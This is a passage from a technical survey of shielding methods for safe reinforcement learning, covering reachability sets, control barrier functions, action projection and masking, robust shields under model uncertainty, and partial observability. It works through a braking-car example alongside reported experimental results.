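They fix the directions of the generators and let the solver choose the centre and the generators' lengths. They also replace the dynamics with a linear approximation and treat the approximation error as an extra disturbance. This makes the problem convex, so a solver can find the optimum efficiently, but for most systems the shield has to solve it again at every step.

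A zonotope used to represent the set of safe actions may leave some of them out. Zonotopes are symmetric about their centre, so a nearby limit on one side can shrink the set on the other side too (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025, *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*).

A designer without a large invariant set can instead compute which states the system could reach over several steps. The shield follows the proposed action with a planned sequence of later actions and computes a set containing every state that could result. The proposed action is safe if none of these states is unsafe and the final ones all lie in a small set where the system can stay safe indefinitely, such as the states in which the car is parked.

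#### Hamilton-Jacobi analysis

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis finds W by computing a value V(s) for every state s. V(s) is the smallest signed distance to an unsafe state that the system will ever reach from s if the controller acts optimally against worst-case disturbances. States with a negative value are outside W.

For a car that can change its acceleration at any moment, the safest choice is full braking, which stops the car in a distance of v²/2 if the maximum deceleration is 1. The value is therefore V = d − v²/2, or 1.6 in the state above. Most systems have no such formula, so a program computes V numerically on a grid of states, much as the backward algorithm does with yes-or-no values.

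The method can handle bounded disturbances and safe sets of any shape, but its grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In 2023, Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four variables, citing a 2018 survey. At 100 points per variable, the grid has 100 million points for four variables, a trillion for six, and 10²⁴ for twelve.

Methods that use zonotopes avoid this grid. For most set descriptions, the computation needed to find reachable states grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. In Krasowski and colleagues' study, the bottleneck was converting W into inequalities, which took too much computation for larger systems. Stolz and colleagues skipped the conversion by checking whether one zonotope contains another, and computed safe action sets for a quadrotor with 12 state variables and four actions. Walter and colleagues used the same kind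 of check in 2025. Checking containment exactly can be very hard, so both groups use a simpler test that may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one.

### Replacing an unsafe action

In action replacement, the shield replaces the agent's proposed action with a safe one, which doesn't have to be similar to the original. The shield can sample the replacement at random from the set of safe actions or take it from a fallback controller.

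Krasowski and colleagues describe several versions. Fisac and colleagues (2019) let the agent act freely until the system reaches the edge of W, where the safest controller from the Hamilton-Jacobi analysis takes over. The car could accelerate by any amount until V reached zero, and would then have to brake fully. Fisac and colleagues argue that on real machines, whose behaviour is uncertain, moving away from danger as strongly as possible works better than projection. Shao and colleagues (2021) sample several actions near the agent's proposal and take the closest safe one, or use a fallback if none is safe.

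### Projecting onto the nearest safe action

Action projection changes the proposal as little as possible. Given a proposed action a, the shield solves

minimise ‖â − a‖² over all safe actions â.

If the safe set is convex, there is exactly one nearest safe action. In the example, projection changes an acceleration of 0.8 to 0.2 and leaves 0.1 unchanged.

The nearest safe action always lies on the edge of the safe set, and taking it can leave few safe actions at the next step. After accelerating by 0.2, the car is 1.4 from the wall at a speed of 2.2, and its only safe action is full braking. Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments that a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly left the agent with very few safe actions. They suggest projecting to a point some distance inside the set.

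#### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h(s) is positive inside a safe set of states and zero on its edge. The shield lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Suppose the action enters the dynamics linearly, so that the state changes at the rate m(s) + b(s)a. The condition is then

∇h(s) · (m(s) + b(s)â) ≥ −α(h(s)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. (The minus sign is missing from the version that Krasowski and colleagues print, which would force h to keep growing.) The condition is linear in â and the projection minimises a squared distance, so the shield has to solve only a quadratic program, a type of problem that solvers handle quickly.

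For the car, h = d − v²/2 works. Its rate of change is −v − va, so if α(h) = κh, the condition becomes

a ≤ κh/v − 1.

At d = 3.6 and v = 2, h is 1.6. With κ = 1.5, the limit on acceleration is 0.2, the same as before. With κ = 1 it is −0.2, so the car has to start slowing down earlier. When h reaches zero, the only action allowed is full braking.

Finding h is the hard part. The obvious choice for the car, h = d, fails because the rate of change of distance is −v, which does not depend on the acceleration, so the condition does not restrict the car's choice of acceleration. Krasowski and colleagues note that the search is especially difficult when obstacles move, and that computing a barrier function automatically can take time exponential in the number of state variables. The guarantee also depends on the controller being able to react at every instant, so a controller that updates once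 a second needs an extra safety margin.

#### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter plans several steps ahead and needs only a small set of states that are safe indefinitely, called the safe terminal set. It checks that the system can still get there after the proposed action, and changes the action as little as possible if it cannot:

```
find actions a[0], a[1], ..., a[L−1] that minimise
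    the distance between a[0] and the proposed action, such that
        every action is within the machine's limits
        every predicted state satisfies the safety constraint
        the last predicted state is in the safe terminal set

if the solver finds a plan:
    take a[0] and store the rest as the backup plan
otherwise:
    take the next action in the backup plan
```

If the system follows the backup plan to its end, it reaches the terminal set, where a known controller can keep it. The method resembles the model-predictive shielding described earlier, but the solver can choose a new plan at every step instead of simulating a fixed backup policy.

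For the car, the terminal set can be all the states in which it has stopped before the wall. If the agent proposes an acceleration of 0.8 at d = 3.6 and v = 2, the result depends on the horizon L:

| Steps in the plan | Action taken | Rest of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1, −1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −1, −1, −0.2 |

As with recovery-based shielding, too short a horizon makes the filter too strict, but a longer one gives the solver a larger problem.

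If disturbances can affect the system, the plan has to work for all of them. According to Krasowski and colleagues, this requirement often restricts the method to linear models when the machine is fast. Moving obstacles are another difficulty, because a state that is safe to stop in now may not be safe later.

#### How projection can hide the way to a better action

Projection can also interfere with learning. In the example, it turns proposals of 0.3, 0.8 and 1 into the same action, 0.2, with the same reward. If the best acceleration is −0.1, an agent that proposes 0.8 gets no sign that a slightly lower proposal would be closer to it. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and compare two ways of building projection into training.

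The designer can treat projection as part of the environment. The learning algorithm stays the same, and its critic, the network that estimates the value of actions, has to learn the effect of projection from data. If projection maps 0.3, 0.8 and 1 to the same safe action, a perfect critic would assign all three the same value, and the agent would have no slope to follow. Real critics make errors, which can create enough of a slope for the agent to follow.

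Alternatively, the designer can make projection the last layer of the policy and calculate gradients through it. Moving an unsafe proposal slightly along the direction of projection does not change the executed action, so the gradient in that direction is zero. With a single continuous action, as in the car example, the whole gradient is zero.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two arrangements give identical updates for algorithms such as A2C, which uses a stochastic policy and estimates the values of states rather than actions. For TD3, which uses a deterministic policy, the difference was large. They trained agents to balance a pendulum and a quadrotor, steer around obstacles and manage a building's energy use. Projection in the policy did slightly better on the pendulum but clearly worse on the other three tasks, where some runs failed to converge.

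A penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions restores the missing direction. When projection is part of the environment, the designer can subtract this penalty from the reward. When it is part of the policy, the designer can add the penalty to the training loss, but this pulls proposals only to the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues therefore trained a second critic that predicts future penalties and can also guide the agent into the interior of the set.

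Projection in the policy, with the better of these two remedies, matched or beat projection in the environment with a distance penalty on every task with TD3, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. Penalised projection in the environment is therefore the more practical starting point, although the weight of the penalty needs tuning, because a large weight made performance much worse on the pendulum. With A2C, every remedy slightly reduced performance on the obstacle task.

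### Masks for continuous actions

Krasowski and colleagues proposed a simple mask for continuous actions that shifts and shrinks the full set of actions to fit the safe set. It requires both sets to be boxes with the same centre, which is rarely true of a real safe set. Stolz and colleagues developed three masks for more general convex sets.

#### The ray mask

The ray mask draws a line from the centre c of the safe set through the agent's action a and moves the action along it towards the centre:

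g(a) = c + (λ_safe / λ_all) · (a − c).

Here λ_safe is the distance from the centre to the edge of the safe set in that direction, and λ_all is the distance to the edge of the full action range.

In the car example, the centre of the safe set is −0.4. Above the centre, the safe set extends 0.6 and the full range extends 1.4, so the mask multiplies distances from the centre by 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. An action of 0.8 is 1.2 from the centre and becomes −0.4 + 0.43 × 1.2, or about 0.11. The mask also changes some actions that were already safe, such as 0.1, which becomes about −0.19. Below the centre, both sets end at −1, so actions there stay the same.

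This mask never maps two different actions to the same one, which avoids aliasing. Stolz and colleagues prove that PPO can keep using the probability of the agent's original action, so the update is the same whether the mask is part of the policy or the environment.

Walter and colleagues proposed a hyperbolic version that changes actions near the centre less and sends most unsafe actions close to the edge. It replaces the distance from the centre, λ, with

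λ_safe · tanh(λ / λ_safe) / tanh(λ_all / λ_safe).

#### The generator mask

With the generator mask, the agent chooses a number from −1 to 1 for each generator of the safe zonotope, and the mask calculates the action as c + Gz, where z is the list of chosen numbers. In the example, the centre c is −0.4 and the only generator has length 0.6, so a choice of 0.8 gives −0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.08. For intervals, the ray and generator masks agree only if the safe interval and the full range have the same centre, although Stolz and colleagues describe the two masks as equivalent.

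The calculation is quick, but a complicated zonotope may have many more generators than the action has dimensions. The agent must then choose more numbers, and several choices can produce the same action.

The following table compares the methods. For the generator mask, the first row of numbers is the agent's choice of z.

| Method | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | Anything from −1 to 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
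| Projection | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Ray mask | 0.11 | −0.19 | −0.7 |
| Hyperbolic ray mask | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.76 |
| Generator mask | 0.08 | −0.34 | −0.82 |

The ray and generator masks are safe only if the agent's output stays within its range. PPO usually draws actions from a normal distribution, which has no limits, so the program has to clip the output before applying the mask. Without clipping, the generator mask would turn an output of 1.5 into an acceleration of 0.5, which is unsafe.

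#### The distributional mask

The distributional mask is the closest counterpart of a discrete mask. It sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the safe set and scales up the rest:

π_safe(a | s) = π(a | s) / ∫ π(b | s) db, for safe actions a,

where the integral covers the safe set.

The agent explores the safe set differently under each method. If an untrained agent picks accelerations uniformly at random between −1 and 1, the distributional mask spreads its choices evenly over the safe set, while projection moves 40% of them to exactly 0.2. The ray mask puts 70% of them in the upper half of the safe set.

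With continuous actions, a program can't add up the probabilities of the permitted actions, as it can with many discrete ones. It has to estimate an integral and draw samples from an irregular shape. To draw the samples, Stolz and colleagues run a random walk inside the safe set for N³ steps, where N is the number of parts in an action. They also leave the gradient of the integral out of the policy update because it is too hard to calculate, so the update is approximate.

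### Replacement, projection and masking compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on two balancing tasks, keeping a pendulum upright and making a quadrotor hover despite disturbances. The quadrotor moves only in a vertical plane and has six state variables and two actions. All the methods used the same control invariant set. The researchers used five algorithms: TD3, SAC, deep Q-networks (DQN), and PPO with discrete and with continuous actions. SAC, like TD3, learns continuous actions from stored experience. They trained each combination with ten random seeds.

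All the shielded agents stayed safe. Averaged over the five algorithms, random replacement earned the highest rewards on the quadrotor task and intervened less often than projection. The table gives results after training without penalties. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the percentages show how often the shield changed an action.

| Algorithm | Random replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|
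| PPO, continuous | −0.39, 23% | −0.31, 47% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13, 2% | −0.34, 46% |
| TD3 | −0.19, 12% | −0.25, 26% |
| DQN | −0.05, 0% | −0.09, 12% |
| SAC | −0.15, 5% | −0.20, 52% |

The results behind the average vary by algorithm. With continuous PPO, projection beat replacement, and the interval mask was the worst of the three (−0.43), though it was the best with TD3 (−0.16). Replacing unsafe actions with those of a fallback controller worked better than random replacement when the algorithm was continuous PPO, but worse when it was TD3, SAC or discrete PPO.

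With random replacement, both discrete agents also did better than all three continuous ones. A short list of actions can therefore be good enough for a simple task, even though it leaves out some possible actions.

Small numerical errors also sometimes kept the projection solver from finding a solution, so the program had to reuse an earlier one or call the fallback controller. Krasowski and colleagues recommend projection only to designers who already have a control barrier function or a predictive controller.

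### Three masks on four tasks

Stolz and colleagues compared their masks with random replacement and ordinary PPO on four tasks, again with ten seeds. In the Seeker task, the agent must reach a goal on the other side of an obstacle. In two others, it balances a quadrotor, first in a plane and then in three dimensions. In Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk without exceeding a limit on the combined output of its six motors. This limit never changes, so the program does not have to recompute the permitted set at each step.

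The table gives the average return after training, followed by the training time in hours.

| | Seeker | Quadrotor, 2D | Quadrotor, 3D | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions permitted | 70% | 28% | 25% | About 8% |
| Ordinary PPO | −71.0, 0.05 | −0.80, 1.05 | −1.00, 0.49 | 1, 0.35 |
| Random replacement | −60.2, 0.82 | −0.25, 2.78 | −0.68, 1.77 | 235, 0.88 |
| Ray mask | −20.5, 0.87 | −0.26, 3.14 | −0.63, 2.03 | 1,942, 0.96 |
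| Generator mask | 18.6, 0.70 | −0.25, 2.53 | −0.68, 1.53 | 1,444, 0.56 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7, 1.62 | −0.23, 4.08 | −0.66, 3.13 | Not completed, about 60 |

The masks clearly beat replacement in Seeker and Walker2D, but the two methods differed little on the quadrotor tasks. In Walker2D, ordinary PPO learned almost nothing, because an episode ended whenever the agent exceeded the power limit. Without the limit, it earned an average return of 2,178, slightly more than PPO with the ray mask, but only 0.05% of its actions would have been within the limit.

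The generator mask did worse than the ray mask in Walker2D, probably because the agent had to choose 36 numbers, one for each generator of the zonotope, to control six motors. In early tests with a rougher zonotope of 12 generators, the generator mask did better than the ray mask.

Computing the safe set at every step took much of the time in the first three tasks. In Seeker, even the generator mask made training about 15 times slower than ordinary PPO. The permitted set in Walker2D is fixed, so training there was only 1.6 times slower with the generator mask and 2.7 times slower with the ray mask. It was about 170 times slower with the distributional mask, because that mask's random walk needs 6³ = 216 steps to draw a single action, so Stolz and colleagues did not complete its evaluation.

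### Why the rankings differ

Krasowski and colleagues found that replacement performed best on average, while Stolz and colleagues favour the generator and ray masks. Their results are similar on the quadrotor tasks, the only kind of task they share, where Stolz and colleagues also found that replacement did about as well as masking. The masks' large advantage comes from Seeker and Walker2D, which Krasowski and colleagues did not include.

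The masks were also different. Krasowski and colleagues used boxes, which suited their quadrotor because one action set the thrust and the other set the tilt. In the later study, the actions were two separate thrusts, each of which affected both lift and tilt. When Stolz and colleagues tried to fit a box to the safe set there, the solver often found no solution, so the older mask would not have worked.

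The training set-ups differed too. Stolz and colleagues used only PPO and tuned its settings separately for each method. In the earlier study, random replacement did worse with continuous PPO than with any other algorithm. Stolz and colleagues did not test projection, so their results do not show whether a ray mask is better than projection.

Part of the gap in Seeker may come from testing the agents without the randomness their policies had during training. That randomness helped agents with replacement reach the goal often in training, but none of them reached it in ten sample runs afterward.

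Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking works better than replacement when safe actions make up a large enough share of all actions. The results on the three tasks with safety constraints fit this, but those on Walker2D do not. Only 8% of actions were permitted there, yet the ray mask's return was about eight times that of replacement. The share of safe actions alone therefore does not reliably predict which method will do better.

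### Projection against the ray mask

In 2025, Walter and colleagues made the missing comparison between projection and the ray mask, testing both on a pendulum, a quadrotor and a home energy system with a battery and a heat pump. Besides PPO and SAC, they used short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), which calculates gradients directly through a simulator instead of estimating them from samples. The table shows average returns over ten seeds, excluding runs that never converged. Values closer to zero are better.

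| Task | Algorithm | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | SHAC | −8 | −8 |
| Pendulum | SAC | −1,083 | −424 |
| Pendulum | PPO | −10 | −12 |
| Quadrotor | SHAC | −333 | −251 |
| Quadrotor | SAC | −338 | −377 |
| Quadrotor | PPO | −402 | −379 |
| Energy system | SHAC | −89,167 | −8,793 |
| Energy system | SAC | −150,179 | −1,843 |
| Energy system | PPO | −2,293 | −339,006 |

Neither method was better overall. In the energy system, the ray mask performed far better with SAC and far worse with PPO. Walter and colleagues think the mask hurt PPO's performance by shrinking the effect of changes along the ray. On the pendulum, SAC scored −14 without a shield and did far worse with either method. SAC relies heavily on the probability of the action it chose, and here the shield executed a different action without reporting the change to the algorithm.

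Aliasing appeared in these tests too. Two of the ten SHAC runs with projection got stuck on the pendulum, which has only one action dimension, while none did with the ray mask. Adding the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions to the training loss reduced the number of stuck runs to one and brought SHAC with projection roughly level with unshielded training. With the same loss term, the hyperbolic ray mask converged in all ten runs of every task and gave the best policy on the quadrotor.

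Walter and colleagues also tried a ray mask that needed less computation, changed only unsafe actions and used a rough estimate of the safe set's centre. It intervened less but did worse with SHAC, both on the quadrotor (−432 compared with −251) and in the energy system (−79,594 compared with −8,793). They conclude that a smooth mapping matters more for learning than leaving safe actions unchanged.

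On the pendulum, projection made training 4.5 to 5.1 times slower, and the ray mask made it 7.5 to 9.9 times slower. The ray mask took longer mainly because the program had to estimate the centre of the safe set at every step. If the designer can specify the safe action set in advance, the centre is already known and the ray mask needs much less computation.

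## When the model is unknown, wrong or only partly observed

Every guarantee a shield gives depends on its model of the environment. The model can omit an event that happens in the real environment, or include it with the wrong probability. These two errors look different in a log of the agent's steps.

### How model errors appear in logs

The earlier shield assumes a dry road, but the real road is sometimes wet. A log might contain a step in which the car accelerates six cells from the wall, slides and ends up two cells away, when the model only allows it to end up three cells away. The model gives this outcome a probability of zero, so a single such entry proves the model wrong.

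We can conclude much less from a log without slides. If the car makes 1,000 moves without sliding, the chance of a slide could be as high as 0.3% per move, at 95% confidence. It could be even higher on stretches of road the car has not visited.

Now suppose the model includes brake failures but puts their probability at 1%, when the real figure is 5%. At four cells and speed 2, the shield calculates a 1.01% risk for holding speed, so it permits the action under a 2% limit. The real risk is 5.2%. Every step in the log is possible under the model, so the designer has to count brake failures to detect the error. One failure in 20 attempts to brake would be unremarkable, since a 1% failure rate produces at least one 18% of the time. Five failures in 100 attempts would be strong evidence against the model, because a 1% rate produces five or more only about 0.3% of the time.

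A worst-case shield ignores probabilities, so this second kind of error does not affect it.

### Monitors that compare predictions with reality

Fulton and Platzer's method includes a monitor that tests the model at every step. It checks whether the new state is one that the model allows, given the previous state and action:

```
before each step:
    choose an action that the model shows to be safe
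    predicted ← all next states that the model allows

after the step:
    if the observed state is not in predicted:
        treat the safety proof as no longer valid
```

As long as every step passes, the proof applies and the agent takes only verified actions. After a mismatch, the agent stops its usual task and tries to return to states where the model is accurate. A designer could also switch to a fallback action or a more cautious shield.

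A monitor detects a surprise only after it has happened, which may be too late. In the wet-road example, the car can no longer stop after the slide. If it had made the same move ten cells from the wall, it would have ended up six cells away, with enough room to stop on a slippery road. Switching to the slippery-road shield would then have prevented a crash.

Detecting wrong probabilities in the model requires a monitor that counts outcomes and applies a statistical test. If the monitor repeats the test after every step, it needs a stricter threshold, or chance alone will eventually trigger a false alarm.

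### Estimating a model from data

A designer who does not know the probabilities can build a check from observed transitions:

1. Count how often each action in each state led to each next state.
2. Turn each count into an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence.
3. Calculate the risk of each action using the worst probabilities within the intervals.
4. Permit the actions whose worst-case risk is within the limit.
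5. Repeat these steps as more data arrive.

The intervals narrow as data accumulate, so the shield gradually permits more actions. Suppose the car's brakes have failed in 1% of attempts so far, and the designer knows that the failure rate is the same in every state. For two standard ways of computing the interval, the table gives the highest plausible failure rate at 95% confidence, followed by the resulting risk of holding speed at four cells and speed 2.

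| Attempts to brake | Clopper-Pearson interval | Hoeffding interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.4%, risk 5.7% | 14.6%, risk 16.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.8%, risk 1.9% | 5.3%, risk 5.6% |
| 10,000 | 1.2%, risk 1.2% | 2.4%, risk 2.4% |

With a limit of 2%, a shield using Clopper-Pearson intervals permits holding speed after 1,000 attempts, while one using Hoeffding intervals still blocks it after 10,000. Hoeffding's formula is simpler. The interval is the observed rate plus or minus √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)), where N is the number of attempts and δ is the accepted chance of error.

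These figures cover a single probability. For a whole model, the designer has to divide the allowed chance of error among all the unknown probabilities. Dividing 5% among 1,000 probabilities makes each Hoeffding margin only 1.7 times as wide.

When an action has several possible results, the algorithm gives each next state its minimum probability, then hands out the remainder, starting with the most dangerous state. Suppose that flying north takes a drone:

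- into a building with probability 1–4%
- into a neighbouring cell, where the risk is 10%, with probability 5–15%
- into the intended cell, where there is no risk, with probability 80–95%

The worst combination is 4%, 15% and 81%, which gives a risk of 5.5%. The best is 1%, 5% and 94%, which gives 1.5%.

### Robust shielding

In June 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extended their risk budget to models that give each probability as an interval. The weighted average of the agent's new budgets must not exceed its current budget, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. They prove that if every interval contains the true probability, every policy the shield permits stays within the risk limit for the whole run.

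They used Clopper-Pearson intervals with an overall confidence of 95%. There is at most a 5% chance that the data were misleading enough for some interval to miss the true value, in which case the guarantee may fail. This does not mean that 5% of runs may be unsafe.

The method in their experiments needs a simulator that can sample any action in any state. It also needs some knowledge about which transitions are possible, because no amount of data can prove that an unobserved transition never happens. The designer can either list the possible transitions or assume a minimum probability for each. With a minimum of 1%, the shield can rule out unobserved transitions once the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed ones add up to more than 99%. For the braking car, this would take about 1,200 samples of an action that always had the same result. The check would miss a hazard rarer than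 the assumed minimum.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their robust shields on two versions each of the streaming, bomb-grid and Pac-Man tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. A comparison shield, which treated the observed frequencies as exact, often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety requirement when it had small or moderate amounts of data. The robust shields met the requirement throughout, and their rewards approached those of a shield that had the true model as the number of samples increased. In one Pac-Man version, too little data made the intervals so wide that no robust shield existed.

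Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three seeds. That is too few to confirm a small risk limit, so the main evidence for the guarantee is the proof.

### The shield blocks the data it needs

A cautious shield blocks an action until data show that it is safe, but the agent cannot collect data about a blocked action. The shield may therefore block a safe action forever. The simulator solves this problem, which is much harder to solve on a real machine.

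When the model is unknown, a shield can be built from data collected by a policy that has already run. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built shields from fixed datasets using Hoeffding intervals with 90% confidence. The designer must still know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The guarantee covers the risk of each permitted action, assuming safe choices afterwards, so it does not limit the total risk of a run.

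They repeated each experiment 1,000 times. In their largest task, a Pac-Man maze with 118,000 states, the worst ten policies learned with a shield did better on average than the average policy learned without one, at every dataset size. The advantage was greatest with little data. In a task of crossing a frozen lake, shielded learners with small datasets avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. The method avoids new exploration, but someone already took the risk of collecting the data, and the shield has no information about actions the old policy never took.

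#### Exploring outside the shield

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) describes an agent that collects its own data. The designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. At each step, the agent has a 5% chance of ignoring the shield and picking a random action from the full set. Otherwise, it takes the best action that the shield permits. The method recomputes the shield from the accumulated data every 1,000 episodes.

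The random actions gather the missing data, but they remove any strict guarantee of safety during training. In an episode of 20 steps, the agent has a 64% chance of making at least one choice without the shield. When the agent explored only within the shield, it missed better routes in two of the five test tasks.

The default shield allowed a 5% risk over the next 100 steps. If no action met this limit, it permitted those within one percentage point of the safest. The results are averages over 100 repetitions:

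| Task | States | Chance that the final policy violates the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding another aircraft | 1,665 | 8.3% |
| Passing a predator | 400 | 4.5% |
| Avoiding sinkholes | 400 | 3.6% |
| Choosing between two roads | 202 | 0.0% |
| Flying near a gravity well | 2,000 | 3.9% |

Without a shield, the corresponding figures were 40.1% for the two roads and 99.2% for the gravity well. But near the gravity well, the shielded agent earned a reward of 8.27, compared with 19.86 for an agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

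The default method of estimating intervals has no guarantee for a finite amount of data, so the 8.3% in the aircraft task does not contradict a theorem. A version with Hoeffding intervals has such a guarantee for its estimates, but it needed more data and sometimes remained too imprecise to be useful.

The designer can also make the shield optimistic by using the best probabilities within each interval. It then permits untested actions until data show that they are risky. In the aircraft task, the cautious shields did not produce safer policies than optimistic ones. They kept the agent on the first route that looked acceptable, even though a safer one may have existed.

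#### Learning about one action from another

An agent can also learn about forbidden actions from data about permitted ones when the two share some structure. If the car's brakes fail at the same rate everywhere, the car can test them ten cells from the wall, where a failure does no harm, and use the result to calculate the risks at four cells.

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues use a more general version of this idea in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (April 2026). They assume that every transition probability is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. Data from one state therefore help to estimate the weights used for all the others. The designer must supply the features, a finite list of actions and an initial safe set.

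The algorithm is designed to find a probabilistic version of a control invariant set. From every state in the set, some policy can keep the system inside it for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The algorithm works backwards from the last step to estimate the probability of staying inside, then subtracts a safety margin from each estimate, with a larger margin where data are scarce. It removes states whose reduced estimate is below 1 − ε and repeats these steps until the set stops shrinking.

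The algorithm must use different data to choose the set and to certify it, because the chosen set may have looked safe in the first dataset only by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore test each candidate set on data from an independent run. If the set passes, the designer can accept it with a chosen confidence level η. The system must collect this second dataset without adapting its policy to the first, which is another drawback on a real machine.

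They tested the method on a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill without leaving a permitted range of positions and speeds. The shield used three actions and a grid of 6,000 points. Each result covers 30 training runs:

| Algorithm | Runs with no violation, without and with shield | Runs that reached the goal, without and with shield |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9, 30 | 23, 28 |
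| SARSA | 9, 30 | 23, 20 |

SARSA is a relative of Q-learning that learns the value of the policy it follows. Its lower success rate with the shield is plausible because the car needs speed to climb the hill and the shield restricts fast movement near the boundary.

The experiment set the safety margin with a tuning parameter rather than a stated confidence level, so it does not test the guarantee directly. All 30 runs were safe, but at 95% confidence the true violation rate could still be nearly 10%.

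### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Even with a perfect model, if the agent does not know which state it is in, a shield can permit only actions that are safe in every state the agent might be in. Suppose the car's sensor measures distance only to within one cell. If it reads 3 at speed 2, the real distance could be 2, 3 or 4. Holding speed is safe at 3 and 4 but not at 2, so the shield must block it.

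To apply this rule, the shield keeps a list B of possible states, called the belief support. After action a and observation z, the new list is

B′ = {s′ : some s in B can lead to s′ after a, and the agent could observe z in s′}.

The update requires only the possible transitions and observations, not their probabilities.

Checking each possible state separately is not enough. Suppose a robot knows there is a hole immediately to its left or right, but not on which side, and it must move sideways. Each possible state has a safe action, but no action is safe in both. The shield has to keep the robot out of this situation, so it must look ahead over lists of possible states instead of individual states. The backward algorithm works as before, except that each node is now a list.

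The number of non-empty lists grows exponentially with the number of states, and a model with 37 states has about 137 billion. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) report in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that finding a policy that certainly avoids unsafe states and eventually reaches a goal with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete, which means that no algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time in the worst case. Practical methods can still be fast on particular models because they do not go through every list.

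#### Shields for small models

Carr and colleagues used a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of logical conditions. They computed shields for six grid tasks:

| Task | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a maze with an uncertain position | 37 | 2 seconds |
| Travelling with limited fuel | 270 | 6 seconds |
| Collecting valuable rocks | 331 | 19 seconds |
| Evading a faster robot | 4,232 | 142 seconds |
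| Intercepting another robot | 4,705 | 116 seconds |
| Avoiding patrolling robots | 5,976 | 167 seconds |

They then trained agents with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. Some agents trained with a shield that the researchers switched off after 1,000 episodes, either suddenly or by gradually applying it less often. The table shows the average number of violations across the six tasks in experiments of 5,000 episodes:

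| Shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

Gradually removing the shield taught the agents to avoid most dangerous actions, but did not preserve the safety guarantee. Giving the agents the list of possible states without a shield helped them learn, but did not prevent violations.

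The shields also made learning easier in the maze. An agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but reached the goal after about 47 steps with one. The shields helped less when the goal was hard to find. While evading the faster robot, a random agent reached the exit about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one.

#### Splitting the world into regions

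In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide a model into smaller ones, for example by splitting a grid into quarters. Each smaller model includes the states just outside its region, so that its shield can check moves out of the region. At run time, each shield checks actions against the agent's possible states in its own region, and the agent may take only actions that all the shields permit.

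The table compares a single shield with the compositional method. The limit was 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

| Task and size | States, single | Time, single | States, compositional | Time, compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 10 | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| Maze, 20 | 401 | Not finished | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Limited fuel, 10 | 1,201 | 816 s | 651 | 150 s |
| Limited fuel, 16 | 4,609 | Not finished | 1,235 | 860 s |
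| Evasion, 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Interception, 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
| Interception, 16 | 49,235 | Not finished | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

The model sizes listed in the 2025 paper support a smaller claim than its stated improvement of two orders of magnitude in the size of environment a shield can handle. The largest model with a single shield had 10,368 states, and the largest listed model that only the compositional method could handle had 49,235, about five times as many. One evasion task was larger, but building its full model exceeded the time limit.

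Agents with the compositional shields had no violations. During learning, they completed 75% of runs successfully, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield. Both groups reached 95% afterwards.

The proof shows that no permitted action enters an unsafe state, but a designer using this method should also check that the next region's shield has a permitted action wherever the agent can arrive. Suppose one region of the braking problem covers distances of 4 or more. Its shield could let the car enter the next region at a distance of 1 and a speed of 3, because the car has not yet crashed. The car would then have no safe action in the next region.

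### Shields learned from accidents

Without a usable model or enough data for intervals, a program can still learn from examples which actions to block. The simplest version records each state-action pair that led to an accident and blocks it in future. If all the actions in a state are blocked, the program also blocks any action that leads to that state.

This works for the braking car, but 18 state-action pairs cause an immediate crash, and the program might have to experience all of them. Carr and colleagues raise this objection to an approach that Shperberg, Liu and Stone proposed in 2022, because the agent has to take catastrophic actions before it can learn from them. In a random environment, a single accident or success is also not enough to show how risky an action is.

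A neural network can generalise from a few accidents to similar states, which should reduce the number of accidents. It can also generalise wrongly and permit a dangerous action or block a useful one. Human judgements can replace some of the accidents as training examples. Saunders and colleagues had a person block dangerous actions at first, then trained a classifier to imitate those decisions. The person can prevent the early accidents if they recognise the danger in time, but the classifier may fail in situations unlike its examples.

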